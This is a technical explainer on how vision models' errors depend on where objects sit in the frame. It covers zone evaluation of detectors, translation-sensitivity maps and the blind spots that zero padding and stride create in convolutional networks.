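# How a Vision Model's Failures Vary Across the Input Image

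## What it means to map a model's failures over an image

A vision model takes an image and returns a prediction, such as a label for the main object or a box around every car. How often the prediction is right can depend on where the object is in the image. Researchers study this by running the model on many images, or on many versions of one image, and plotting its errors or output by position in the image.

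*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) started from a puzzling failure of a traffic light detector. The detector found a small light with a high score in one frame of a driving sequence and missed it in the next, though little had changed except that the car had moved forward and the light's vertical position had shifted slightly. In a similar scene, the detector gave a plainly visible light a score of 7%, far below the cut-off for reporting a detection, and shifting the image up or down restored a high score. Alsallakh and colleagues then ran the detector on a series of images, each with a single light in a different place, and coloured each place by its score, which revealed that the failures filled a band of the frame.

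The same symptom occurs with objects other than traffic lights. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, describe objects that a detector misses in a few video frames but finds in all the others. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room at various places. The detector found the elephant in some places, missed it in others and labeled it a chair in one. As the elephant moved, the detector also stopped detecting other objects in the room, including a cup and a book.

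### Three maps that look alike

Here $u$ is a position in the frame, and $f(x)$ is whatever number the tester records when the model runs on image $x$, such as its confidence in the correct label. People use names like "spatial sensitivity" for at least three functions of $u$, which measure different things.

The error map is the model's error rate as a function of where the object lies, over many images:

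$$E(u) = \Pr[\text{the model is wrong} \mid \text{the object lies at } u]$$

To estimate $E(u)$, a tester sorts the objects in ordinary labelled images by position and counts the model's mistakes in each part of the frame. The model stays fixed, but the objects, backgrounds, sizes and lighting all vary, and the tester averages over them. $E(u)$ therefore mixes the effect of position with the effects of every other difference between objects in the middle of photographs and objects at the edge.

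A moved-object map removes that mixture. The tester takes one object $o$ and one background $b$, pastes the object in at $u$, and records

$$M(u) = f(b \oplus_u o)$$

where $\oplus_u$ stands for pasting at $u$. Object and background stay fixed, and nothing gets averaged unless the tester repeats the sweep with other objects. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave an early version. The base image was a handwritten digit in the middle of a black 40 by 40 pixel frame, and the shifts ran up to ten pixels in each direction, which makes 441 positions. At each one Kauderer-Abrams measured the distance between the network's output for the shifted digit and its output for the centred one, then divided by the typical distance between outputs for different digits. A value of 0 means that the shift made no difference, and a value of 1 means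 that the output moved as far as if the digit had been another digit. The published maps average this over many examples of each digit.

A moved-object map depends on its background. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint objects onto roads, making 2,000 copies of each scene with one object in each copy. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes, repeatedly missed objects in certain regions. The misses still clustered when the object was always a robot. But the regions differed between scenes, prompts and models, so a blind spot found on one street is poor evidence of where the detector will fail on another.

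In a sensitivity map the object stays where it is. The tester alters the region around $u$, by covering it or by pasting something over it, and records the change in the output:

$$S(u) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus u})$$

where $x_{\setminus u}$ is the image with that region altered. The original occlusion experiment, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), moved a grey square over a picture and monitored the classifier. A large $S(u)$ means that the output depended on what was at $u$ in this one image. It carries no information about how the model would do if the object were somewhere else.

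These maps can disagree for the same model. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that detectors do worse near the border of ordinary test images, but that the central cell had no advantage when the objects were cut out and placed in a three-by-three grid on black. $E$ sloped while $M$ was roughly flat. Objects on a black background are odd inputs, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of position in natural scenes. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. The models' behaviour depended on where the relevant image sat in a composite picture, but whiting out 400 regions of the composite one at a time showed that the regions that mattered moved with the relevant image. The study concludes that the bias does not arise in perception, which neither map alone would have supported.

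### What the model computes

A classifier ends in a list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and $p_c$ is the model's confidence in class $c$. Because the confidences share a fixed total, confidence in "dog" can fall merely because the score for "cat" rose. A map of confidences may therefore look different from a map of raw scores, and a map of right and wrong answers leaves out every change that stops short of flipping the label.

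Most of the older results concern convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, and the next layer repeats the operation on that grid. Since the same weights apply everywhere, shifting an object should shift the response without otherwise changing it, and for years many people assumed that these networks were largely unaffected by an object's position.

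Two details spoil the argument. At the edge of the frame the filter hangs over empty space, so designers add padding, a border of invented values that are usually zeros. As Alsallakh and colleagues count it, a pixel well inside the frame enters nine of the sums that a 3 by 3 filter computes, while a corner pixel enters only four under a one-pixel border of zeros. The other detail is stride, the step by which the filter moves. At a stride of 2 the layer keeps every second position, and an object that shifts by one pixel falls differently on the coarser grid. Signal engineers call the resulting distortion aliasing; *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* reports it in a network whose first layer had a stride of 4. (Testers use the same word, stride, for the distance between neighbouring positions on their own test grid.)

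The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence it. The field grows with every layer. Two 3 by 3 layers in a row cover 5 by 5 pixels, and in a deep network the field can extend far beyond the object, so pixels outside the object can affect its label. Rosenfeld and colleagues give an example in which a detector labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. When they blanked everything outside the cat's box, the label stayed "zebra". When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat, the label changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog".

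Vision transformers, the standard design in newer systems, instead cut the image into small squares and represent each by a vector, its patch token. A common configuration has a 14 by 14 grid, which gives 196 tokens. Attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information, ignores their order, so the designer has to supply positions separately. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing so. Absolute encodings add a position vector to each token once, at the input. Rotary encodings leave the tokens unchanged and, at every layer, rotate the vectors that attention compares. The angles of rotation depend on the patch's row and column. Models with absolute encodings use position even when the task is only to name the object. When Mannes and colleagues shuffled these models' internal position features among the patches, without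 changing the image, accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark fell by 24 to 31 percentage points.

*What DINO saw* (2026) reports a positional bias in the patch tokens of every tested model in the DINO series, which learns from images without labels, and much less in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. A model with little positional bias in its tokens may still perform unevenly across the image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) tests a wide range of CLIP models for trouble with objects away from the centre.

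### Boxes, overlap and average precision

Detectors need a different measure because they have to find objects as well as name them. They output a list of boxes, each with a score and a class. To judge whether a box is correct, testers compute its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 34 pixels, the IoU drops just below 0.5, the usual threshold for a match.

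Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole list in one number. The tester sorts the boxes by score and works down the list, computing at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that match a real object) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The widely used COCO benchmark averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The threshold greatly affects AP for small objects, because an error of a few pixels is a large part of the box. The traffic light detector of Alsallakh and colleagues had an AP of 80% at a threshold of 0.2, 50% at 0.5 and less than 4% at 0.75.

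A map of a detector's failures depends on which quantity the tester plots. *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* (2020) found that detection rate and average confidence fell for small objects near the border and were lowest in the corner, while the IoU of the boxes followed no consistent pattern.

### Why one score is not enough, and for whom

If $\rho(u)$ is the share of test objects that lie at $u$, the overall error rate is

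$$\bar{E} = \sum_u \rho(u)\,E(u)$$

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so on most test sets $\rho$ is large at the centre and failures near the border have little effect on the overall score. Even when objects are spread evenly over the frame, a local failure can barely lower the score. A model that always fails in one cell of a nine-by-nine grid and never fails elsewhere still scores 98.8%. *CIVET* (2025) tested the vision-language models Molmo and Qwen2-VL on a grid of the same size. They named the colour of a single object correctly 98% and 99% of the time, but their accuracy varied with the cell, and Molmo did worst in the top right corner.

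People need the map most when their cameras have a $\rho$ unlike the benchmark's. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb enters a car's view from the side, and a fire can start at the edge of what a fixed camera covers. Testers of driving systems, of medical image readers and of robots all face some version of this problem. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) points out that a detector can miss a pedestrian or a worker without emitting any warning. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that aggregate AP on driving benchmarks gives little information about where a detector fails. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network reaches its output, need sensitivity maps to see which parts of an image a given output depends on, whether or not the output is correct.

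### Measuring at some positions and guessing the rest

A tester measures the map at only finitely many positions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and fills in the rest by some rule. The crudest rule is to enlarge the grid of measurements to the size of the input. *Convolutional neural network based decoders for surface codes* (2023), on networks that correct errors in quantum computers, describes a 4 by 4 mask moved in steps of 4 over a 28 by 28 input. This gives 49 measurements, which the plotting step enlarges to the full 784 cells.

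More careful rules fall into two families. The first fits a surrogate model, a simple function that approximates the network on altered versions of a single image. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes the simplest form, the tangent to the class score, $f(x) \approx w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is the derivative at that image. The tangent is reliable only for small changes, so it is unsuitable for predicting the effect of covering a quarter of a dog. The second family interpolates smoothly across the frame, for instance with a Gaussian process, which also gives an uncertainty for each estimate.

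Such a map can be wrong at the tested positions or between them. At each tested position, an error map shows the proportion of objects the model got wrong, which is subject to sampling noise. With 100 objects and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Mütze and colleagues warn that their maps show extreme values more often at the outer border because few painted objects landed there. A sensitivity map has no such noise, because an ordinary network returns the same output each time it runs on the same image, but its values can still mislead if the alteration adds something new to the image. When Mütze and colleagues placed plain white ovals on road scenes, Grounding DINO reported an object in 175 of 179 images. Collecting more data at the tested positions does not reveal failures between them. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved their objects in steps of 10 pixels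 for most tests, so a narrower band where the model misses objects could lie entirely between two rows of the grid.

A finer grid, the obvious solution, requires many more runs of the model. Moving a 50-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 2 pixels gives 88 positions across and 88 down, or 7,744 runs in all. Halving the step roughly quadruples the count. Fleuret, in the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, puts the ideal number at one run per pixel, or about 50,000 here. The strongest detector that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested took 1.83 seconds per image on 2018 hardware, so 7,744 runs would have taken almost four hours for one image and one kind of filling.

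Current hardware is far faster, but the number of runs also multiplies with every image, filling and size. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) set out to do this kind of sweep on 50,000 images, using ten patches designed to fool classifiers, each at three sizes. A complete sweep would take about 15 billion runs, counting only placements that lie fully inside the frame. They call their benchmark spatially exhaustive, but the totals they give range from 100 to 150 million, about 1% of the full grid.

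The tests described so far alter one region at a time. Testing every pair of the 7,744 positions would take about 30 million runs. A tester can skip those runs only if the effects are additive, meaning that altering two regions together changes the output by the sum of their separate effects.

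## Error rates by image zone on ordinary test sets

The usual benchmark runs on an ordinary test set are enough to map a model's errors across the image. Zheng and colleagues standardized the sorting of objects by position in a procedure called zone evaluation, which they applied to ten detectors and five datasets. The zone nearest the border scored lowest in every case.

### The procedure and the main results

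The tester divides the image into non-overlapping zones that together cover it. For each zone, the tester keeps only the true objects and detections whose centres lie inside it, and computes average precision from these to get the zone precision. The tester then takes the variance of the zone precisions, which is zero for a detector that does equally well in every zone.

Zheng and colleagues mostly use five rings, nested like picture frames. Let $R_i$ be the rectangle that remains after trimming $i/10$ of the width from the left and from the right, and $i/10$ of the height from the top and from the bottom. Its sides are $1 - i/5$ of the frame's sides, so the ring between $R_i$ and $R_{i+1}$ covers this share of the image:

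$$\left(1-\frac{i}{5}\right)^2-\left(1-\frac{i+1}{5}\right)^2=\frac{9-2i}{25}$$

The rings cover 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4% of the image, from the border inwards. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, the border ring is 64 pixels wide at the sides and 48 at the top and bottom, and the central zone is 128 by 96 pixels.

The table shows Zheng and colleagues' results for GFocal, a detector that proposes boxes at every point of a regular grid. PASCAL VOC is an older benchmark with 20 classes of everyday objects. The last three datasets come from practical applications.

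| Test set | Overall AP | Border (36%) | Second (28%) | Third (20%) | Fourth (12%) | Centre (4%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | 52.2 | 34.3 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Face masks | 71.3 | 60.4 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 70.9 | 13.1 |
| Fruit | 76.6 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 75.3 | 83.8 | 56.2 |
| Helmets | 49.7 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 47.8 | 3.0 |

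The COCO row uses ResNet-50, a standard network for extracting image features, while the other rows use the smaller ResNet-18. This difference in networks accounts for some of the gap between COCO and VOC, but not most of it. With ResNet-50 on VOC, the border ring scores 40.9 and the centre 59.7, and the variance is still 41.5.

All 13 detector configurations in the COCO comparison score lowest in the border ring and highest in the centre, but the variance across zones ranges from 12.9 for YOLOv5-m to 26.9 for DETR, a detector that uses a transformer to output a short list of boxes. DETR and GFocal have the same overall AP, 40.1, but GFocal scores higher in the two outer rings, which make up 64% of the image, and DETR in the three inner ones. However, the difference in the border ring is only 1.3 points and has no error bar.

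The newest detector in the results that Zheng and colleagues published with their code is YOLOv8-s, from 2023. It scores higher than the older YOLOv5-s in every zone, but the gain is 10.1 points in the central zone (48.5 against 38.4) and only 4.6 in the border ring (33.4 against 28.8), so its scores are less even across the image. All of the detectors discussed here predate 2025. Nobody seems to have published zone results for detectors released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models have the same profile.

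### Why the zones do not average to the overall score

GFocal's overall AP on COCO is higher than its score in four of the five rings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that performance in 96% of the image area is lower than AP. That is correct, but overall AP is not an average of the zone values, so the comparison exaggerates the problem.

In *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection*, an earlier version of the same work, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that one of their detectors scored 42.8 in the left half of the frame, 44.5 in the right half and 49.3 on the whole image. The whole-image score is higher than the score for either half, so it cannot be a weighted average of the two.

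This is partly because AP depends on a ranked list, and merging the lists from two zones changes which false detections rank above which correct ones. The benchmark also computes AP for each class and weights every class equally, so three buses in a zone can count for as much as three hundred people. If a zone has no true objects of a class, the standard COCO evaluation code by Dollar and Lin (2015) records a precision of −1 and leaves that class out of the zone's average.

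Zone boundaries cause a further loss. If the centre of a true object lies just inside one zone and the centre of its detection lies just inside the next, the rule, taken literally, counts one good detection as two errors, a missed object in the first zone and a false detection in the second. This can happen to large objects even when the box is very accurate. A box 300 pixels wide that sits 15 pixels too far to one side still has an IoU of 0.90 with the true box. Where the ring boundaries are 64 pixels apart, a 15-pixel error crosses one 23% of the time.

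Split pairs would help explain the result for the two halves, since the line between them runs down the middle of the frame, where objects are most crowded. They may also have contributed to a result in the earlier version, where GFocal's AP on VOC fell from 51.9 to 46.7 when Zheng and colleagues left out a central rectangle covering just 1% of the image. Zheng and colleagues take the drop as a sign that a tiny central area dominates AP. But if an object's centre lies inside the rectangle and its detection's centre lies just outside, the object is removed and the detection stays. It then counts as a confident false detection, which lowers AP more than a low-ranked one would.

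*A Comparison of Deep Learning Methods for Cell Detection in Digital Cytology* (2025) first matches detections to true cells, then keeps or drops each matched pair based only on where the true cell lies. The same rule would work for image zones.

Split pairs do not explain the low scores at the border. No centre can cross the edge of the image, so the border ring can lose pairs only over its inner boundary. It has less than half as much crossable boundary for its area as any other ring. If objects are spread evenly within each ring, splitting makes the measured gap between border and centre smaller than the real one. Comparing zones with each other is therefore safer than comparing a zone with overall AP, because even a detector with no spatial bias could score lower in its zones than on the whole image.

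The earlier version proposes combining the zone precisions into a single number, weighting each by its zone's share of the image area. GFocal scores 35.7 on this measure and DETR 35.3. This weighting makes sense for a fixed camera, where objects may appear anywhere in the image, but less sense for a phone, because its user will point it at the subject.

### How far to trust a zone value

Error rates measured in small zones are imprecise because each zone contains few objects. Zheng and colleagues also divided the VOC frames into 11 by 11 cells. The test set has 14,976 objects, an average of about 124 per cell, or six per cell for each class. If a detector's true detection rate for a class is 70%, the rate measured on six objects has a standard error of 19 percentage points. Estimates for the corner cells are even less precise, because objects cluster towards the middle of the frame.

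Average precision has no equally simple formula for its standard error, so testers usually use the bootstrap. They draw images at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recompute the average precision for each zone. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a zone's results gives its interval. To compare two zones, testers should compute the difference in each repetition and build the interval from those differences. They should draw whole images, not individual objects, because objects in the same photograph share its lighting and blur.

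Sometimes the resampling unit has to be larger than an image. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) covers mountain search imagery from 15 locations, and one location holds 1,312 of the 3,091 people in the test set. A second model that re-scored the detector's candidates raised recall by 8.8 points. Resampling whole locations gave an interval of 2.4 to 12.5 points for that gain, which is wide because the result depends so heavily on one location.

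Zheng and colleagues publish their zone values without confidence intervals, but comparing the two versions of their study gives a rough idea of how stable the values are. For GFocal with ResNet-18 on VOC, the border ring's score rose from 31.5 in the earlier version to 34.3 in the later one, and the centre's rose from 52.8 to 56.1. The gap between border and centre hardly changed (21.3 and 21.8 points). Overall AP changed by only 0.3, so the zone scores may have risen more because of how the zones were scored than because of the detector.

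Noise also inflates the variance over zones. If five zones had the same true score and each measurement had an independent standard error of 2 points, the expected variance would be $4 \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 3.2$. That is slightly more than the 3.0 in the helmet row, so the small differences between its zones may be due to noise.

However, the helmet detector's variance across zones rose from 3.0 to 30.5 when Zheng and colleagues replaced the rings with five horizontal strips. Heads and helmets in this dataset lie mostly in the upper part of the frame, and a ring mixes the top of the image with the bottom. For fruit, the variance fell from 56.2 with rings to 20.8 with horizontal strips and 13.7 with vertical ones. Similar performance across one set of zones is therefore weak evidence that a detector has no spatial bias.

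Hard boundaries also turn a gradual change into steps. On COCO, the estimate for an object jumps by 6.4 points when its centre crosses from the border ring into the next, although the detector's performance need not change so abruptly. The border ring also covers more than a third of the image, so its single score can hide a much sharper drop in the last few pixels before the edge. Thinner rings would reveal such a drop but would each contain fewer objects. Müller, Brummel and Braun (2021), in *Spatial recall index for machine learning algorithms*, instead give each pixel its own recall value. Smooth interpolation goes further by sharing data between neighbouring positions.

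### Looking for the cause

Object size could explain the gap in precision between the central zone and the border ring. A labelled box never extends past the frame, so a box whose centre lies in the border ring is at most a fifth of the frame wide or at most a fifth of it high. Boxes in the centre can be any size, and large objects are usually easier to detect. Zheng and colleagues therefore sorted the objects into bands of similar area, computed the zone precisions within each band and averaged them. The gap stayed above 10 points for all three detectors and every band width they tried. This control does not remove differences in shape, because a box with a large area can have its centre in the border ring only if it is long and thin.

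Zheng and colleagues then tested whether position itself causes the bias by arranging cut-out objects in a 3 by 3 grid on a black image of 600 by 600 pixels. They used all 14,976 objects from the VOC test images, scaled to one size. GFocal scored worst in the middle cell, where it should have scored highest if position caused the bias.

They then split the cut-out objects into those from the middle half of the original photograph's width and height and those from everywhere else. In all five datasets, the detector did better on the objects from the middle, wherever they were in the grid. The network's internal features also differed by original position. For objects of the same class and similar size, the average features of central objects in the test set were closer to those of central objects in the training set than to those of border objects. The features of border objects were likewise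 closer to those of other border objects.

Error rates can therefore rise steeply towards the border even if position itself does not affect the detector's accuracy. In that case, the detector would probably still miss a border object after the photograph was cropped to centre it.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to photographer's bias, the habit of placing the subject near the centre of the picture. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* takes the term from research on human vision, where it helps to explain why people tend to look near the middle of images. *HiddenObjects* (2026) finds that objects are strongly concentrated near the centre in COCO, VOC and the detection part of ImageNet. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that the usual test procedure for ImageNet classifiers takes advantage of this bias by cropping each image to its centre. On the VOC grid of 121 cells, the rank correlation between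 the number of objects in a cell and the detector's precision there was above 0.45.

How border objects differ from other objects is less clear. Zheng and colleagues describe the difference as imperceptible to people, and mention blur and occlusion as possible factors that the datasets do not label. But some of the difference is probably quite visible. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024), a dataset of photographs by people with visual impairments, treats contact with the image border as a sign that part of an object is outside the frame. A bus cut off by the frame is still incomplete after someone pastes it into the middle of a black square. The camera's lens may also contribute, because its sharpness varies across the image. Brummel, Müller and Braun, in *Spatial precision and recall indices to assess the performance of instance segmentation*, added simulated defocus to driving images and found that segmentation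 quality in each part of the frame correlated with optical quality there.

Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, also found evidence that position matters. They shifted 100 ImageNet photographs until the object touched the edge, wrapping the pixels pushed off one side around to the other. VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, correctly classified only 7% of the shifted images, compared with 70.8% of ordinary test images.

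Chance cannot explain a drop of this size. Zheng and colleagues point out that 100 images is a small sample, but its standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Distance from the edge is a better explanation. Szabó and Horváth saw little change for smaller shifts and an abrupt fall close to the boundary. Each cell in the black grid is 200 pixels across, so an object in the middle of an outer cell is centred 100 pixels from the edge. Both results can be right if position matters mainly in a narrow strip along the border, where padding distorts the network's response.

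Skewed training can also make a detector's accuracy depend on an object's position. In the earlier version of their study, Zheng and colleagues trained GFocal on VOC but discarded every object in the left half of the image. They mirrored training images at random, so objects from both halves were still used, but only when they appeared on the right. The detector scored 42.0 in the right half of the test images and 28.9 in the left. When they mirrored the test images, the scores swapped sides. The objects were the same, so the gap must come from their position. Keeping one positive training example for each object on the left shrank the gap from 13.1 points to 1.7.

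Szabó and Horváth found a similar but lopsided effect in a small segmentation network trained on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. After training with digits only near the centre, the network's loss (the error measure that training minimizes) was more than 16,000 times higher for digits near the edge, whereas after training with digits only near the edge, the loss was 1.9 times higher at the centre. Real datasets are much less extreme, because some objects appear near the edge.

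### Giving border objects more weight in training

If detectors do badly on border objects because they see too few of them, extra weight in training should help. During training, a detector like GFocal compares many preset boxes with each true object, and the boxes that overlap it enough serve as positive examples. Zheng and colleagues propose spatial equilibrium learning, which in its main form lowers the required overlap towards the border:

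$$\text{IoU} \ge t - \gamma\,\alpha(u)$$

Here $t$ is the detector's usual threshold, $\alpha(u)$ rises from 0 at the centre of the image to 1 at its border, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. More preset boxes then qualify as positive examples for objects near the border.

On VOC, with $\gamma = 0.2$, AP rose from 34.3 to 37.6 in the border ring, fell from 56.1 to 55.4 in the centre and rose from 52.2 to 52.8 overall. Fruit detection improved more, with border-ring AP rising from 60.8 to 65.7. On COCO, with $\gamma = 0.1$, the method helped very little. Border-ring AP rose only from 31.1 to 31.2, and the variance fell mainly because AP in the centre dropped from 43.8 to 42.9, so the lower variance was not an improvement.

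Lowering the threshold by the same amount everywhere barely changed the variance on VOC, which went from 49.4 to 49.1 in the earlier version's figures. Extra positive examples therefore help to even out the scores only if they go to the border. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the number of positive examples in the centre, the detector became better at the border than at the centre. The amount of training signal in a zone clearly affects the score there. But reweighting still left 17.8 points of the original 21.8-point gap between border and centre on VOC. The experiment does not show whether this is because border objects are harder to detect or because this way of adding weight is too weak.

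Changing the training images made a much larger difference to the failure at the very edge. Szabó and Horváth retrained VGG-16 on images randomly shifted by up to a quarter of their width and height. Its accuracy on the 100 images with objects at the boundary rose from 7% to 62%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 70.8% to 66.4%.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a different kind of padding in the final layers of GFocal. The variance across zones on COCO fell from 16.9 to 12.4, but only because the centre lost more AP (2.6 points) than the border ring (0.7 points). Overall AP fell to 38.6.

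## Moving an object across the frame in convolutional networks

A moved-object map isolates the effect of position only if the object's size and background stay the same. Sliding an object across a photograph, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did with their elephant, changes the pixels around it at every step. *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* instead fixes the object in a large scene and moves the crop. The study used 284 cut-out objects and 34 background photographs, each photograph at least 1,600 pixels wide and high, and showed the detector Mask R-CNN an 800-pixel square of the scene at a time. The same bird against the same patch of sky can then appear in the middle of the input or in its corner, although in the corner it has scenery on only two sides.

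### Translation-sensitivity maps

Kauderer-Abrams called the maps of shifted digits translation-sensitivity maps. Let $z(x)$ be the list of class scores for image $x$, and let $x_k$ be the image after a shift of $k = (k_x, k_y)$ pixels. The map is

$$T(k)=\frac{\lVert z(x_k)-z(x_0)\rVert}{m}$$

where $m$ is the median distance between the score lists of images from different classes. Averaging $T$ over images of a digit hides little, because the maps for different images of the same digit were very similar. To compare networks, Kauderer-Abrams also averaged each map over all shifts of the same length. This gives a single curve of sensitivity against distance, but loses any difference between directions.

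The main experiment trained each of five small networks twice, once on 50,000 centred digits and once on 50,000 images made by shifting 12,500 of those digits at random in four ways each. Because the two sets were the same size, any benefit had to come from the shifts and not from extra data. Every network trained on shifted digits, including one with a single convolutional layer, was much less sensitive to position than every network trained on centred digits, including deeper ones. Depth helped only when the training digits were shifted. All of the networks scored between 98% and 99% on the test set, so their accuracy did not reveal these differences.

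The training images probably mattered so much because these networks contain a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every cell of the feature map. If digits never appear near the corner during training, training can't adjust the weights for those cells to recognize digits there.

Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021), in *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested the same 441 shifts on the same digits and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They replaced the distance with cosine similarity,

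$$\cos\theta=\frac{z(x_k)\cdot z(x_0)}{\lVert z(x_k)\rVert\,\lVert z(x_0)\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. On the digits, both measures correlated strongly with classification accuracy. Larger filters made the final output less sensitive to shifts on the digits but made no difference on CIFAR10, so the effect of filter size depends on the task.

Myburgh and colleagues also found that similarity was much lower after the last convolutional layer than at the final output, and concluded that the fully connected layers provide most of a network's tolerance to shifts. However, they warn that cosine similarity tends to fall as the number of values grows, and the convolutional output has 750 values for each digit while the final output has ten. A convolution should also move its response with the object, so low similarity is expected at that stage.

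For detectors, *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) measures how much AP varies when the whole image shifts slightly.

### How identical filters come to depend on position

Many later classifiers replace the large fully connected layers with an average or maximum over each feature map. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that this does not remove all information about position. Their network had a single convolutional layer with one 5 by 5 filter and zero padding, followed by a maximum over the whole map. It learned to distinguish perfectly between an image patch in the top-left corner and one in the bottom-right.

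A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Take a row of $n$ pixels and a filter with three weights:

$$y[t]=f[-1]\,x[t+1]+f[0]\,x[t]+f[1]\,x[t-1]$$

If $f[-1]=1$ and the other two weights are 0, the filter copies every pixel one place to the left. When the row is black except for one bright pixel at place 2 or beyond, the output contains a 1, so its maximum is 1. When the bright pixel is at place 1, its copy would land at place 0, outside the row, so the output is all zeros and its maximum is 0. The maximum therefore depends on whether the bright pixel is at the left edge, even though the weights are the same everywhere.

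A single small filter can detect position only near the edge, but stacked layers extend this range. Kayhan and van Gemert pasted 56-pixel photographs into opposite corners of a black square and added a black border of up to 512 pixels on every side. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels across, could not distinguish the two locations far from the edge, but ResNet-18 still could at 128 pixels. In a standard 224-pixel ImageNet input, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so ResNet-18 can obtain position information anywhere in the image.

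A convolutional network can use padding zeros to detect the image border. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) makes this argument exact for networks that generate images from noise. A noisy pixel has zero probability of being exactly 0, so a patch containing padding zeros must lie at the border. Zeros are a less reliable sign of the border inside an ordinary classifier, where many feature values are also exactly zero.

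Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze each network and trained a small readout layer to produce the same left-to-right gradient for every image. The readout's rank correlation with the true gradient was 0.74 using VGG-16's features, 0.93 using ResNet-152's, and 0.01 using raw pixels. Position was also easier to read from deeper layers. In VGG-16, the correlation rose from 0.10 at the first stage to 0.66 at the last.

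Removing VGG-16's zero padding cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38, but Islam and colleagues did not retrain the network afterward, so part of the drop may reflect general damage to its features. They also trained VGG-16 from scratch to label every pixel of an image, with and without padding. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. They take this as evidence that the task needs position information, but Alsallakh and colleagues offer another explanation: without padding, the pixels in a wide outer area enter far fewer of the network's calculations. In a larger study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues conclude that position information can help or hurt, depending on the task.

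### How zero padding creates blind spots

Alsallakh and colleagues traced the missed traffic lights to zero padding. They averaged the detector's feature maps over the test images and saw lines that matched nothing in the scenes. They then gave the detector an all-zero input, so any variation across a feature map had to come from the network itself.

In the first layer, the padding and the image are both zero, so the output is constant. The layer adds a fixed number, the bias, so this constant is generally not zero, but the next layer's padding is. Units at the border of the second layer therefore compute a different value from units elsewhere. This produces a frame one pixel wide, with lower values at the left edge and higher values at the other three. Each later layer spreads this disturbance to neighbouring units and adds new zeros at the border. The frame thickens into several lines,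 which are spreading inwards by the eighth layer.

Layers with a stride of 2 make the disturbance spread faster. After four such layers, neighbouring cells of the feature map are 16 input pixels apart, so each further 3 by 3 layer can carry it another 16 pixels into the image.

Strided layers can also apply the padding unevenly. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter moves in steps of 2 over a map with 224 columns, numbered 0 to 223, and a column of zeros is added on each side, at −1 and 224. The filter starts on columns −1, 0 and 1 and ends on columns 221, 222 and 223, so it covers the zeros on the left but not those on the right. If the map has 225 columns, the filter covers both. The padding stays even through all five strided layers of a ResNet only if the input width and height are each one more than a multiple of 32.

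The standard ImageNet input of 224 pixels breaks this rule at every strided layer. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers on 225-pixel inputs, made by adding a constant strip with no new image content, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Each gain is small enough to be chance variation in training, but all five classifiers improved, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if gains and losses were equally likely.

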